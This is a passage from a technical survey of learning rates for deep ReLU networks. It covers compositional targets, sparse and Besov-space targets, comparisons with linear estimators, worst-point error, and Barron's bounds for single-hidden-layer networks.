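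$$x(1-x)=R_1(x)+R_2(x)+R_3(x)+\cdots$$

At $x=1/4$, for instance, $R_1$ is $1/8$, $R_2$ is $1/16$ and all later terms are zero, so the sum is $3/16$, which equals $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac34$. Stopping after $m$ terms leaves an error of at most $2^{-m}$. The sum of those $m$ terms has $2^m$ linear pieces, but each fold needs only a few units. A network with one hidden layer would need a separate unit for every change in slope.

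Multiplication follows from the parabola. Writing $g(x)=x(1-x)$, we have

$$xy = g\Big(\frac{x-y+1}{2}\Big)-g\Big(\frac{x+y}{2}\Big)+\frac{x+y}{2}-\frac14 .$$

Schmidt-Hieber shows that a network with $m+4$ hidden layers of six units each multiplies two numbers in $[0,1]$ to within $2^{-m}$, so 24 layers bring the error below one in a million. No weight exceeds 1, whereas the formula for $x^2$ with smooth activations needs larger weights as the accuracy improves. To multiply more than two numbers, the network multiplies them in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on.

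With multiplication available, the network can compute polynomials. For a constituent with $t$ inputs, the proof divides the cube $[0,1]^t$ into about $N$ small cubes with sides of length $N^{-1/t}$. Within each small cube, a Taylor polynomial matches the constituent to within about $N^{-\beta/t}$. The network computes all of these polynomials and blends them together. Its total error is at most a constant times

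$$N\,2^{-m}+N^{-\beta/t},$$

where the first term comes from inexact multiplication and the second from the Taylor polynomials. The number of nonzero weights is at most $141\,(t+\beta+1)^{3+t}N(m+6)$. For $\beta=2$, the factor in front of $N(m+6)$ is about 440,000 when $t=2$ and $4\times10^{13}$ when $t=8$. Schmidt-Hieber did not try to minimise these constants, so they say little about the size that a real network needs.

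The last step connects the constituents. Applying a ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once, so a positive number can pass through extra layers unchanged. This allows subnetworks of different depths to run side by side. Errors pass upward much as they did for Lipschitz constituents, except that rough stages now bring in a power. If $e_i$ is the error after stage $i$ and $\delta_i$ is the error of that stage's own subnetworks, then

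$$e_i \le \delta_i + Q\, e_{i-1}^{\min(\beta_i,1)}$$

for some constant $Q$. Following an early error through all later stages raises it to the power $\prod_{\ell>i}\min(\beta_\ell,1)$. An error of $N^{-\beta_i/t_i}$ at stage $i$ therefore becomes about $N^{-\beta_i^*/t_i}$ in the output, which is where the effective smoothness comes from.

Applying the inequality that splits the prediction error into approximation, estimation and optimisation error to this construction gives a learning rate. The estimation term depends on the number of nonzero weights and hardly at all on the number available, because a network with $s$ nonzero weights can use at most $s$ units in any layer, and we can delete the others without changing its output. Up to logarithms, the estimation error is $N/n$ and the squared approximation error is $N^{-2\beta^*/t}$ for the slowest stage. They balance at $N=n^{t/(2\beta^*+t)}$,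 which gives $\phi_n$. With a thousand examples and constants set to one, this means 10 small cubes for each constituent of the tree, compared with 100 for a general function of eight variables.

### Where the logarithmic depth comes from

The depth grows with the sample size because of the multiplication error $N2^{-m}$. More examples reduce the estimation error, so the multiplications have to become more accurate too. Their error has to shrink as a power of $1/n$, and each fold halves the error bound, so about $\log_2 n$ folds are enough. For the eight-input tree, the theorem requires at least about $9\log_2 n$ hidden layers, or 90 for a thousand examples and 180 for a million.

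Schmidt-Hieber concludes that networks should get deeper as samples get larger. But in his proof, even a general smooth function with a single stage requires logarithmic depth, so the growth comes from building curved functions out of linear pieces, not from composition. *Analysis of the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network* (2020) obtains a similar rate with the smooth sigmoid activation while keeping the number of hidden layers fixed and increasing only the width.

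A forerunner of Schmidt-Hieber's theorem also used a fixed depth. Bauer and Kohler (2019), in *On deep learning as a remedy for the curse of dimensionality*, had in mind technical systems built from modules, where each module uses only a few quantities. In their model, each constituent takes $d^*$ inputs. At the lowest level these are weighted sums of the original variables, and at higher levels they are outputs of the level below. Each level can also add up several such constituents. If all constituents have smoothness $p$ and the upper ones are Lipschitz, a suitable network reaches the rate

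$$n^{-2p/(2p+d^*)}$$

up to logarithms. The 2017 theorem of Kohler and Krzyżak had covered only $p\le1$, so with $d^*=5$ it could not give a rate faster than $n^{-2/7}$. With $p=3$, Bauer and Kohler's theorem gives $n^{-6/11}$.

Their network for the eight-input tree has six hidden layers at any sample size $n$, two for each level of the target. In exchange for this fixed depth, the weights may grow like a power of $n$. The network is also larger than the rate suggests. With a thousand examples and the unknown constant in its width set to one, their formulas give 4,307 weights.

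### A matching lower bound

Schmidt-Hieber also proved that every estimator has a worst-case error of at least a constant times $\phi_n$ on this class of targets. The proof uses targets in which every stage except the slowest is simple. The earlier stages pass on $t$ of the inputs unchanged. The slowest stage computes a function of those $t$ inputs made up of many small bumps, each either present or absent. The smoothness condition allows a bump of width $h$ to have a height of about $h^{\beta}$, which the later stages turn into $h^{\beta^*}$.

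About $nh^t$ examples fall on each bump, and the bump changes their outputs by at most about $h^{\beta^*}$. When $nh^{t+2\beta^*}$ is small, the noise hides the bump, so no method can reliably detect it. The largest width at which this happens is about $h=n^{-1/(2\beta^*+t)}$. The resulting mistakes produce a squared error of about $h^{2\beta^*}$, which equals $\phi_n$.

This argument works only if the early stages can deliver $t$ independent inputs to the slowest stage. The theorem therefore requires $t_i\le\min(d_0,\dots,d_{i-1})$, so that no constituent takes more inputs than any earlier stage receives. A target violates this condition if it computes three functions of a single input $x$ and combines them with a function of three variables. The upper bound would use $t=3$, although the target is a function of one variable and may be much easier to learn. The eight-input tree meets the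 condition, since its stages receive eight, four and two numbers and each constituent takes two. We can build the hard targets inside the fixed tree by setting $h_1=x_1$, $h_2=x_3$ and $h_7=v_1$, and putting the bumps in $h_5$.

These hard targets depend on only two of the eight inputs. A composed target is therefore as hard to learn as its hardest constituent, up to constants and logarithms. But the lower bound holds for every method, deep or shallow, so it does not show that deep networks learn faster than shallow ones. Schmidt-Hieber proves that certain wavelet estimators suffer from the curse of dimensionality on functions of the sum $x_1+\cdots+x_d$, but does not prove this for shallow networks.

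### Whether the connections have to be sparse

Schmidt-Hieber's theorem limits the number of nonzero weights but not their positions, so finding the best fit would mean searching over positions as well as values. Bauer and Kohler fix the positions in advance, which requires knowing how many levels the target has and how many inputs each constituent takes. Neither approach resembles ordinary training, which adjusts all the weights of a fully connected network.

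Kohler and Langer (2019), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*, proved that ReLU networks can achieve similar rates without sparse connections. Their result covers fully connected networks with a fixed width and a depth that grows quickly with the sample size, as well as networks with logarithmic depth and a growing width.

The narrow shape works because it gives a smaller approximation error for the same number of weights. With $W$ weights and constant width, Kohler and Langer approximate a $p$-smooth function of $d$ variables to within $W^{-2p/d}$, compared with $W^{-p/d}$ for earlier constructions. Depth also increases the estimation error, which is about $WL/n$ up to logarithms. In a network of constant width, $L$ is proportional to $W$, so this error is about $W^2/n$. Balancing it against the squared approximation error $W^{-4p/d}$ again gives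 Stone's rate, $n^{-2p/(2p+d)}$. For composed targets, the number of inputs to a constituent replaces $d$.

Filling in the missing connections of a wide sparse network can roughly square the number of weights, because a fully connected network of width $H$ has about $H^2L$ weights. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* attributes to this increase the slow rate of $n^{-\beta/(\beta+d)}$ that Farrell and colleagues had obtained for fully connected networks. With $\beta=d=2$, that rate is $n^{-1/2}$ instead of $n^{-2/3}$, so an error of 0.01 requires $10^4$ examples instead of $10^3$. The 2025 paper recovers the faster rate, up to logarithmic factors, with a network whose width is the square root of the original width.

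*Deep Neural Expected Shortfall Regression with Tail-Robustness* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) extends the approximation result to networks of almost any shape. Up to logarithmic factors, its error bound scales as width times depth, raised to the power $-2\gamma^*$, where $\gamma^*$ is the smallest ratio $\beta/t$ among the constituents. Extra width is therefore about as useful as extra depth once a network is large enough to follow the target's stages. The paper also reduces the constants. For $\beta=2$, one factor in the bound grows with the number of inputs $t$ like $t^2$, compared with $2^t$ in a previous bound, which at $t=20$ means 400 instead of about a million. This improvement applies to the mean squared error of the approximation. A similar bound at every input would need a width that grows exponentially with $t$.

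Fully connected networks are easier to train, but in these theorems they have to be small. Schmidt-Hieber allows far more weights than examples if most of the weights are zero. He mentions AlexNet, an image classifier with 60 million weights and 1.2 million training images. Kohler and Langer count every weight, so the total has to grow more slowly than the sample size. Neither theorem covers a fully connected network with more nonzero weights than examples.

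### Low-dimensional inputs at every stage

Composition can also combine with low-dimensional data. In *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions*, the relevant dimension for each constituent is that of the set on which its inputs lie. This is the Minkowski dimension, which is $m$ if covering the set takes about $\epsilon^{-m}$ cubes of side $\epsilon$. It equals the usual dimension for smooth surfaces and is also defined for irregular sets such as fractals.

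Suppose the original inputs lie on a three-dimensional surface, and the last stage combines 20 features that are Lipschitz functions of them. Lipschitz functions cannot increase the dimension of a set, so the 20 features lie on a set of dimension at most three. For $\beta=2$, the rate for that stage is therefore $n^{-4/7}$, compared with $n^{-1/6}$ if we count variables and set $t=20$. An error of 0.01 then takes about 3,200 examples instead of $10^{12}$.

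The early layers only approximate the features, so their outputs may lie slightly off the low-dimensional set. The proof handles this by counting cubes only at the scale that the desired accuracy requires, where a slightly thickened surface still looks three-dimensional. The network then stores polynomial coefficients only for the cubes that the features can reach.

This result makes compositional sparsity less restrictive, because a constituent can have many inputs if they vary together. It also makes the benefit of composition harder to isolate. In the example, the original inputs already lie on a three-dimensional surface, so methods that ignore the stages could achieve the same rate if the whole target had smoothness 2. Composition improves the rate further when the constituents are smoother than the whole target, or when their inputs have a lower dimension than the original data.

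### Average error and worst-point error

All of these rates concern the squared error averaged over inputs. A network can have a small average error and still be badly wrong in a small region, which matters if someone uses it to choose a treatment for an individual patient. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks*, studied the largest error at any input. They proved that for ReLU networks fitted by least squares, the worst case over smooth targets is at least of order

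$$n^{-1/(d+1)},$$

however smooth the targets are. The inputs in this theorem are uniform on the cube, the noise is bounded, and the networks have bounded weights and slopes, so irregular data or wild oscillations cannot be the cause.

The same networks can have the best possible average error. For eight inputs and smoothness 2, their root-mean-square error shrinks like $n^{-1/6}$, up to logarithms, but their worst-point error can shrink no faster than $n^{-1/9}$. Raising the smoothness to 8 improves the first rate to $n^{-1/3}$ but does not change the second limit. At a rate of $n^{-1/9}$, halving the worst-point error takes 512 times as many examples.

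The difference comes from narrow spikes. A function with bounded slope can be wrong by $\delta$ at one point and correct again at a distance of about $\delta$. Such a spike occupies a volume of about $\delta^d$ and adds about $\delta^{d+2}$ to the mean squared error, so in high dimensions it hardly affects the average. If the function's higher derivatives are also bounded, a spike of the same height has to be wider, so a small average error rules it out. ReLU networks have creases, so their higher derivatives are not bounded in this way.

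Ding and colleagues then considered smooth activations such as the SiLU, $x/(1+e^{-x})$, which resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner. For composed targets and light-tailed noise, they prove a worst-point rate close to

$$n^{-\gamma^*/(2\gamma^*+2)} .$$

For the eight-input tree, $\gamma^*=1$ and the rate is about $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many examples. The number of original inputs does not appear in the exponent.

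This guarantee covers only networks whose derivatives of every order stay within a fixed bound, and it makes the strong assumption that the best approximation to the target is one of them. Ding and colleagues prove such a bound for their approximating networks only outside a small part of the cube. The two theorems also don't prove that replacing ReLU with SiLU helps on the same composed target, because the ReLU result takes the worst case over all smooth functions, while the SiLU result covers composed ones.

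Simulations with eight inputs give the idea some support. The target was a sum of four functions of at most three variables each, and the networks were tiny, with a width and depth of 4. In one setting with moderately heavy-tailed noise, increasing the sample from 512 to 2,048 reduced the worst-point error from 2.09 to 1.51 for ReLU and from 1.92 to 1.18 for SiLU. However, SiLU's average error was higher than ReLU's at 512 and 1,024 examples and lower only at 2,048.

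These figures can't confirm the theoretical rates. Ding and colleagues estimated that the average errors shrank like $n^{-0.63}$ for ReLU and $n^{-0.74}$ for SiLU, both faster than the $n^{-0.5}$ that even a correct model with a fixed number of parameters normally achieves. The networks were probably still moving from learning very little to capturing the main shape of the target.

### The assumption about training

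These theorems all prove their rates for networks whose training error is close to the lowest that any permitted network can reach. Kohler and Langer assume that training finds this minimum or comes within a small term of it. The other results make similar assumptions, and none of the results shows that gradient descent reaches such a low error.

A network can have a low training error in this sense without fitting every noisy output. The permitted networks have too few active weights to fit them all, or are limited in size in other ways, so even the best fit leaves most of the noise unexplained. Schmidt-Hieber notes that fitting the noise does not lead to good predictions in this setting.

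He also proves that the fast rate requires near-perfect minimisation of the training error. If the gap $\Delta_n$ between the achieved and the lowest training error is larger than about $\phi_nL\log^2n$, the prediction error is of the same order as $\Delta_n$. For the eight-input tree with a million examples, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the best possible error is about 0.0001. If training stops 0.01 above the minimum, the prediction error is about 0.01, which a perfectly trained network could reach with a thousand examples.

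## Targets with few large coefficients: jumps, spikes and uneven smoothness

The rates for composed targets depend on how smooth each constituent is at its roughest point. A function that is constant apart from one jump has smoothness zero there, so those theorems give no useful rate for it. Yet three numbers describe it completely: the position of the jump and the value on either side. The sparse-expansion explanation handles such targets by counting the building blocks they need rather than measuring smoothness at their roughest point.

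### A jump in wavelet coefficients

The simplest building block is the Haar wavelet, which is positive on the left half of an interval, equally negative on the right half, and zero elsewhere. At scale $k$ there are $2^k$ copies side by side, each covering an interval of length $2^{-k}$. A copy's coefficient is zero if the target is constant on its interval.

A single jump falls inside only one interval per scale, so at most ten of the 1,023 wavelets in the first ten scales have nonzero coefficients. If the jump has height 1, its coefficient at scale $k$ is at most $2^{-k/2}/2$, so leaving out all scales after the first ten gives a squared error of at most about 0.0005. Ten wavelets are enough if the jump's location is known, but a method that fixes its basis before seeing the outputs needs all 1,023 to achieve the same accuracy for every possible location.

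Hayakawa and Suzuki measure sparsity by sorting the coefficients by size and requiring the $i$-th largest to be at most a constant times $i^{-1/p}$. A smaller $p$ means a sparser target. Keeping the $N$ largest coefficients leaves a squared error of about

$$\sum_{i>N} i^{-2/p} \approx N^{-2\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac1p-\frac12 ,$$

and estimating them from noisy data adds about $N/n$. The two errors balance at $N=n^{1/(2\alpha+1)}$, which gives the rate

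$$n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)} .$$

This rate is $n^{-1/2}$ for $p=1$ and $n^{-3/4}$ for $p=1/2$, and it approaches $n^{-1}$ as $p$ goes to zero. Hayakawa and Suzuki prove that no method can improve the exponent and that deep networks reach the rate up to a factor of $\log^3 n$. The network result assumes that the targets are bounded and that a small network can approximate the wavelet accurately, as it can the Haar wavelet.

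### Smoothness that varies from place to place

Besov spaces apply the same idea to smoothness. We can measure smoothness by how fast the difference between $f(x+h)$ and $f(x)$ shrinks as $h$ does. For a function with a jump of height 1, the difference is 1 on a stretch of length $h$ and zero everywhere else. Its largest value does not shrink, but its average size does. If we average the $p$-th power of the difference and take the $p$-th root, we get $h^{1/p}$. The jump therefore has smoothness 0 for $p=\infty$, $1/2$ for $p=2$ and 1 for $p=1$.

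The Besov space $B^s_{p,q}$ contains the functions whose differences, averaged in this way, shrink at least about as fast as $h^s$. For larger $s$ the definition uses differences of differences, and $q$ finely adjusts how the scales combine. When $p=q=\infty$ and $s=\beta$ is not an integer, the space consists of the ordinary $\beta$-smooth functions. Lowering $p$ admits functions with spikes and jumps, as long as they take up little space.

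### How a network places its pieces

Suzuki builds Besov functions from B-splines. In one variable, the spline of order $m$ is

$$\mathcal N_m(x)=\frac1{m!}\sum_{j=0}^{m+1}(-1)^j\binom{m+1}{j}\,\sigma(x-j)^m ,$$

which for $m=2$ is a smooth bump made of three parabolic arcs. The network computes each $\sigma(x-j)$ with one unit and raises it to the power $m$ with the multiplication subnetworks from Schmidt-Hieber's construction. With several variables, it multiplies one bump per variable. A narrower bump somewhere else, $\mathcal N_m(2^kx-j)$, only needs different weights in the first layer, so training can move and resize the bumps.

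Suzuki's approximation uses about $N$ splines. It includes every spline down to a moderate scale, then only those with the largest coefficients, keeping fewer at each finer scale. The error is about $N^{-s/d}$. For one input with $s=2$ and $p=1$, the error is about $N^{-2}$, compared with $N^{-3/2}$ for the best fixed basis. With constants set to one, reaching an error of 0.0001 takes 100 chosen splines or about 460 fixed ones.

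No step of the learning procedure picks splines explicitly. Suzuki assumes that training finds the best fit among all networks with a limited number of nonzero weights, and this search covers every possible placement of the splines. The resulting error is at most of order

$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)}\log^2 n$$

whenever $s>d(1/p-1/2)$, and no method can have a better exponent. Linear estimators do worse when $p<2$. Suzuki cites a bound by Donoho and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues for one input, which says that their worst-case error is at least of order

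$$n^{-(2s-v)/(2s+1-v)}, \qquad v=\frac2p-1 .$$

The table gives the number of examples needed for an error of 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Target class (one input) | Deep network | Linear estimator, at least |
|---|---|---|
| $s=1$, $p=1$ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| $s=2$, $p=1$ | 320 | 460 |
| $s=2$, $p=2$ | 320 | 320 |

The gap requires smoothness that varies from place to place, and it narrows as the functions become smoother overall. Jumps aren't necessary, since the functions in the second row are all continuous.

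### Why linear estimators cannot exploit sparsity

Hayakawa and Suzuki trace much of the gap to a simple property of linear estimators. Suppose the target is a weighted average of two functions, $h=tf+(1-t)g$. Because the prediction is linear in the outputs, for the same inputs and noise we have

$$\hat h(x)-h(x)=t\,\big(\hat f(x)-f(x)\big)+(1-t)\,\big(\hat g(x)-g(x)\big),$$

where $\hat f$, $\hat g$ and $\hat h$ are the predictions when the target is $f$, $g$ or $h$. Squaring is a convex operation, so

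$$R(\hat h,h)\le t\,R(\hat f,f)+(1-t)\,R(\hat g,g).$$

A linear estimator's predictions are linear in the training outputs, so its error on an average of targets is never larger than its error on the worst of them. Its worst-case error over a class therefore equals its worst-case error over the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of functions in the class. If the hull contains functions that are hard for linear estimators, no linear estimator can do well on the original class, however simple that class is. This argument does not apply to networks, because their predictions are not linear in the training outputs.

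The clearest case is the class of bounded functions on $[0,1]$ that are constant apart from at most $k$ jumps. The average of a thousand functions with one jump each, at different places, is a staircase with a thousand small steps. Such averages can approximate any function of bounded variation, meaning one whose total rise and fall is limited. Linear estimators cannot learn functions of bounded variation faster than $n^{-1/2}$, so they cannot learn functions with a single jump any faster. A network's error is at most of order $(\log n)^3/n$, close to the best possible rate of $n^{-1}$.

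Without logarithms and constants, an error of 0.01 takes 100 examples at the rate $n^{-1}$ and 10,000 at $n^{-1/2}$. If we keep the logarithms, the network's bound is lower than $n^{-1/2}$ only when $n$ exceeds about 24 million, so the theorem says little about small samples. Nor does it separate deep networks from shallow ones. The function

$$\frac{1}{\delta}\Big(\sigma(x-t+\delta)-\sigma(x-t)\Big)$$

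rises from 0 to 1 just before $t$, and as Hayakawa and Suzuki note, one hidden layer is enough to build such steps.

The convex hull does not account for the whole gap. Functions of bounded variation already form a convex class, and the best rate there is $n^{-2/3}$, which linear estimators still miss. A simplified case shows why. Suppose we observe each coefficient $\theta_i$ with noise of variance $\tau^2$ and multiply the observation by a fixed number $c_i$. The expected squared error is

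$$(1-c_i)^2\theta_i^2+c_i^2\tau^2 ,$$

which depends on the target only through $\theta_i^2$. Such an estimator therefore does no better on a class than on the larger set that we get by averaging squared coefficients. If the target is a single coefficient of size 1 in one of 100 positions, averaging the squares gives 100 coefficients of size 0.1. Their absolute values add up to 10 instead of 1, so this target is much less sparse. Suzuki attributes the gap on Besov spaces to this larger set, called the quadratic hull.

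Linear estimators may be at an even larger disadvantage on some sparse wavelet classes. Hayakawa and Suzuki consider classes in which the squared coefficients from scale $m$ onwards add up to at most a constant times $2^{-bm}$. They prove that linear estimators cannot converge faster than $n^{-b/(1+b)}$, a rate that becomes arbitrarily slow as $b$ approaches 0, even with $p$ fixed. But their network theorem needs bounded targets, and the condition on the coefficients guarantees boundedness only for $b>1$, so they have not proved that the gap can be arbitrarily large. For bounded targets in a class that includes the piecewise constant functions, the $n^{-1/2}$ limit on linear estimators still holds, and networks are faster when $p<1$.

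Other methods can also choose their pieces after seeing the outputs. Wavelet thresholding estimates all the coefficients and keeps those that stand out from the noise. *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (Zhang and Wang, 2022) lists it with locally adaptive regression splines and trend filtering among several classical methods that adapt to local differences in smoothness. Neural networks are therefore not the only methods that beat every linear estimator.

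### Why adaptivity does not remove the curse of dimensionality

Suzuki's rate is Stone's rate with $s$ in place of $\beta$, so it still has $d$ in the exponent. Placing splines well lets the network estimate uneven functions at the same rate as even ones, but both are still hard to estimate in high dimensions. The condition $s>d(1/p-1/2)$ also becomes strict, since at $d=100$ and $p=1$, $s$ must exceed 50.

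Suzuki assumes mixed smoothness to weaken the dependence on $d$. Ordinary smoothness of order 2 limits derivatives whose orders add up to at most 2, such as $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1\partial x_2$. Mixed smoothness of order 2 also limits derivatives taken up to twice in every variable at once, such as $\partial^4 f/\partial x_1^2\partial x_2^2$ when there are two variables. Sums of one-variable functions, and sums of products of such functions, have this property if the one-variable functions are smooth enough.

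Under mixed smoothness, the coefficient of a spline shrinks with its total fineness, added up over all variables. A spline that is narrow in many directions at once is then negligible, and the network can leave it out. With eight inputs and ten levels of refinement, a full grid has $2^{80}$, or about $10^{24}$, splines. The sparse grid, which limits the total refinement to ten, has about 28 million. The resulting bound on the learning error is

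$$n^{-2s/(2s+1)}\,(\log n)^{2(d-1)(s+u)/(2s+1)}\,\log^2 n ,$$

where $u$ depends on $p$ and $q$ and is zero in the best case. The power of $n$ no longer depends on $d$, but the power of the logarithm grows with it. The next table evaluates the formulas at a million examples with $s=2$ and $u=0$, leaving out the $\log^2 n$ that both rates share.

| Inputs $d$ | Extra logarithmic factor | Mixed smoothness | Ordinary smoothness |
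|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.2 | 0.00013 | 0.0001 |
| 8 | $2.4\times10^6$ | 39 | 0.01 |
| 20 | $2\times10^{17}$ | $3\times10^{12}$ | 0.1 |

At this sample size, the formula that is supposed to avoid the curse is worse in every row. Part of the problem is that a power of $\log n$ greatly overstates the size of the sparse grid unless $n$ is enormous. Suzuki therefore derives another bound, which for $u=0$ is

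$$n^{-2s/(2s+1+\log_2 e)}\log^2 n .$$

For $s=2$ the exponent is about 0.62 at any $d$, but the proof treats a factor of $e^d$ as a constant. Restoring it multiplies the required number of examples by about 3,000 at $d=8$ and by $10^{43}$ at $d=100$. Suzuki also proves a lower bound with $d$ held fixed. For some choices of $p$ and $q$, the power of the logarithm in this bound grows with $d$ in the same way, so no method can avoid the growth.

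The improvement from mixed smoothness doesn't depend on adaptivity either. A sparse grid is a fixed set of splines, and for many classes with $p\ge2$ the best linear approximation is as accurate as Suzuki's network, so the improvement comes from the stronger assumption about the target.

### Smoothness that depends on direction

A more realistic assumption may be that the target changes quickly in a few directions and hardly at all in the others. An image classifier, for example, should give the same answer when the object moves slightly. Suzuki and Nitanda (2019), in *Deep learning is adaptive to intrinsic dimensionality of model smoothness*, give each direction its own smoothness $\beta_j$ and combine them into

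$$\tilde\beta=\Big(\frac1{\beta_1}+\cdots+\frac1{\beta_d}\Big)^{-1}.$$

They prove that deep networks reach the minimax rate $n^{-2\tilde\beta/(2\tilde\beta+1)}$ up to a factor of $\log^3 n$. If every direction has smoothness $\beta$, then $\tilde\beta=\beta/d$ and this is Stone's rate. Suppose instead that two of 100 directions have smoothness 2 and the other 98 have smoothness 196. Then $\tilde\beta=2/3$ and the rate is $n^{-4/7}$, compared with $n^{-1/26}$ for smoothness 2 in every direction. At the first rate, an error of 0.01 takes about 3,200 examples, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Those constants are large, because the proof needs splines of order 197 and, by its formula, the subnetwork that builds one spline is about 24 million units wide.

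The smooth directions need not line up with the input variables, since the first layer can rotate the inputs. Linear estimators have no such layer. For a target $g(w^\top x)$ that varies along one unknown direction $w$, with $p=1$ and smoothness $\beta>1$, Suzuki and Nitanda compare

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+1)}\ \text{for deep networks with}\ n^{-(2\beta+d)/(2\beta+2d)}\ \text{for linear estimators.}$$

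Suzuki and Nitanda obtain the linear bound from the convex-hull argument, because averaging over directions produces a much larger class. At $\beta=2$ and $d=100$, the exponent is 0.80 for the network and 0.51 for the linear bound. This bound does not establish their conclusion that linear estimators suffer from the curse of dimensionality. As $d$ grows, it approaches $n^{-1/2}$, which is slower than the network's rate, but a linear estimator that could reach it would not suffer from the curse.

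Suzuki and Nitanda also combine uneven smoothness with composition, in a theorem that lets each constituent of a composed target come from one of these Besov spaces. The slowest stage sets the rate, as in Schmidt-Hieber's theorem. Suzuki and Nitanda require $\tilde\beta>1/p$ at every stage, which makes every constituent continuous and rules out jumps.

### Jumps along curved boundaries

Jumps in several dimensions usually lie along a boundary, such as the edge of an object in an image, and wavelets represent them poorly. A boundary in $d$ dimensions crosses about $2^{k(d-1)}$ wavelets at scale $k$, each with a coefficient of about $2^{-kd/2}$. Sorted by size, the coefficients decay with exponent $1/p=d/(2(d-1))$, so the sparse rate becomes $n^{-1/d}$. With eight inputs the rate is $n^{-1/8}$, even if the boundary is flat, because small cubes still have to cover it.

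Imaizumi and Fukumizu (2020), in *Advantage of Deep Neural Networks for Estimating Functions with Singularity on Hypersurfaces*, show that deep networks can also exploit the smoothness of the boundary. Their targets are $\beta$-smooth within each of several pieces and may jump between them. Each boundary has the form $x_j=b(\text{the other inputs})$ for a function $b$ with smoothness $\kappa$. Up to logarithms, the best rate for networks, and for any method, is

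$$\max\Big\{n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)},\; n^{-\kappa/(\kappa+d-1)}\Big\}.$$

With $d=8$, $\beta=4$ and $\kappa=7$, both terms are $n^{-1/2}$. The dimension still matters, but smoother pieces and boundaries can compensate for it.

The network achieves this through composition. A jump from 0 to 1 across the boundary is a step function applied to $x_j-b$. The network approximates the smooth function $b$ and passes the difference through a steep ramp. A step has smoothness zero, so Schmidt-Hieber's effective smoothness would also be zero. But a network that misplaces the boundary by $\epsilon$ is wrong only in a strip of about that width, which adds about $\epsilon$ to the average squared error. This error still shrinks with $\epsilon$, though more slowly than the $\epsilon^2$ usual for a smooth target, which explains why the exponent contains $\kappa$ where a smooth target would have $2\kappa$.

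Linear estimators cannot converge faster than $n^{-\kappa/(2\kappa+d-1)}$, or $n^{-1/3}$ in the same example. An error of 0.01 then takes at least a million examples, compared with 10,000 for the network. Imaizumi and Fukumizu also consider curvelets, which are elongated wavelets designed to follow curved edges. With two inputs and $\beta=\kappa=2$, a curvelet estimator converges no faster than $n^{-1/3}$, while networks reach $n^{-2/3}$. This estimator is linear because it keeps every curvelet down to a chosen scale, so the result does not cover curvelet methods that keep only the large coefficients. In their earlier paper, *Deep Neural Networks Learn Non-Smooth Functions Effectively* (2018), they did not claim that all other methods miss the best rate.

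### Choosing pieces through weight decay

Suzuki's theorem requires a network whose size and number of nonzero weights suit the target class. Ordinary training doesn't impose these limits, but it often uses weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Zhang and Wang prove that this penalty can also select pieces. They study networks that add the outputs of many small, parallel ReLU subnetworks to make a prediction.

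Multiplying one layer's weights and biases by a positive number and dividing the next layer's weights by it leaves a ReLU network's output unchanged. A subnetwork with $L$ hidden layers has $L+1$ layers of weights. To scale its output by $a$ at the lowest total squared weight, it should share the factor equally among them, which costs an amount proportional to $|a|^{2/(L+1)}$. Training with weight decay is then equivalent to fitting a weighted sum of learned functions with the penalty

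$$\sum_j |a_j|^{2/(L+1)} .$$

With one hidden layer, the exponent is 1, and two identical pieces of size $1/2$ incur the same penalty as one piece of size 1. With nine hidden layers, the exponent is 0.2, and the two pieces incur 1.74 times the penalty of the single one. Greater depth therefore favours putting the weight on fewer pieces.

Zhang and Wang show that the guaranteed rate approaches the minimax rate as depth increases, and only the penalty strength needs tuning. Each subnetwork can learn splines of any order, so the same deep network can adapt to different degrees of smoothness, even in different regions. However, the guarantee beats linear estimators only for very deep networks. For functions of one variable whose second derivative has bounded variation, the best possible exponent is $6/7$, and linear estimators cannot exceed $5/6$. The guaranteed exponent is 0.32 with two hidden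 layers and 0.71 with nine, and it passes $5/6$ only beyond 61. The bound also includes an error term that more data does not reduce, although it shrinks exponentially with depth. These exponents come from upper bounds on the error, so they do not prove that shallower networks learn more slowly.

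## How much a single hidden layer can do

Deep networks learn composed targets and targets with sparse expansions at fast rates, and linear estimators can't achieve many of those rates. To attribute this advantage to depth, we also have to know how well a network with one hidden layer learns the same targets. Theorists began to answer this in the early 1990s, long before the theorems on composition were proved.

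### A rate whose exponent ignores the dimension

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, describes a function by its frequencies. He writes $f$ as a combination of waves $e^{i\omega\cdot x}$, where the direction of the vector $\omega$ is the direction in which the wave varies and its length $|\omega|$ is the speed of oscillation. The size of $\hat f(\omega)$ is the amount of each wave in the mixture. His condition is that

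$$C_f=\int |\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega$$

is finite, so that fast oscillations make up only a small part of $f$. On a ball of radius $r$, some shallow network with $K$ sigmoidal units (units whose output rises from 0 to 1) then has a mean squared error of at most

$$\frac{(2rC_f)^2}{K},$$

whatever the distribution of the inputs. The dimension $d$ does not appear in the exponent. If we instead fix $K$ basis functions in advance and fit only their coefficients, the worst-case squared error over functions with bounded $C_f$ shrinks no faster than $K^{-2/d}$. With 100 inputs and all constants set to one, an error of 0.01 takes 100 adjustable units or $10^{100}$ fixed basis functions.

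The upper bound rests on a sampling argument. Barron shows that $f$ is an average of infinitely many sigmoidal units of limited height. If we average $K$ units drawn at random, the expected squared error is about $1/K$, just as the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on the number of people asked and not on the size of the country. At least one draw must have an error no larger than this expected value. A fixed basis fails because exponentially many waves have the same frequency and differ only in direction, and $K$ fixed functions cannot approximate them all well.

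Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, added noisy data. With $n$ examples, the total error is of order $C_f^2/K+(Kd/n)\log n$, and the best choice of $K$ gives

$$C_f\Big(\frac{d\log n}{n}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

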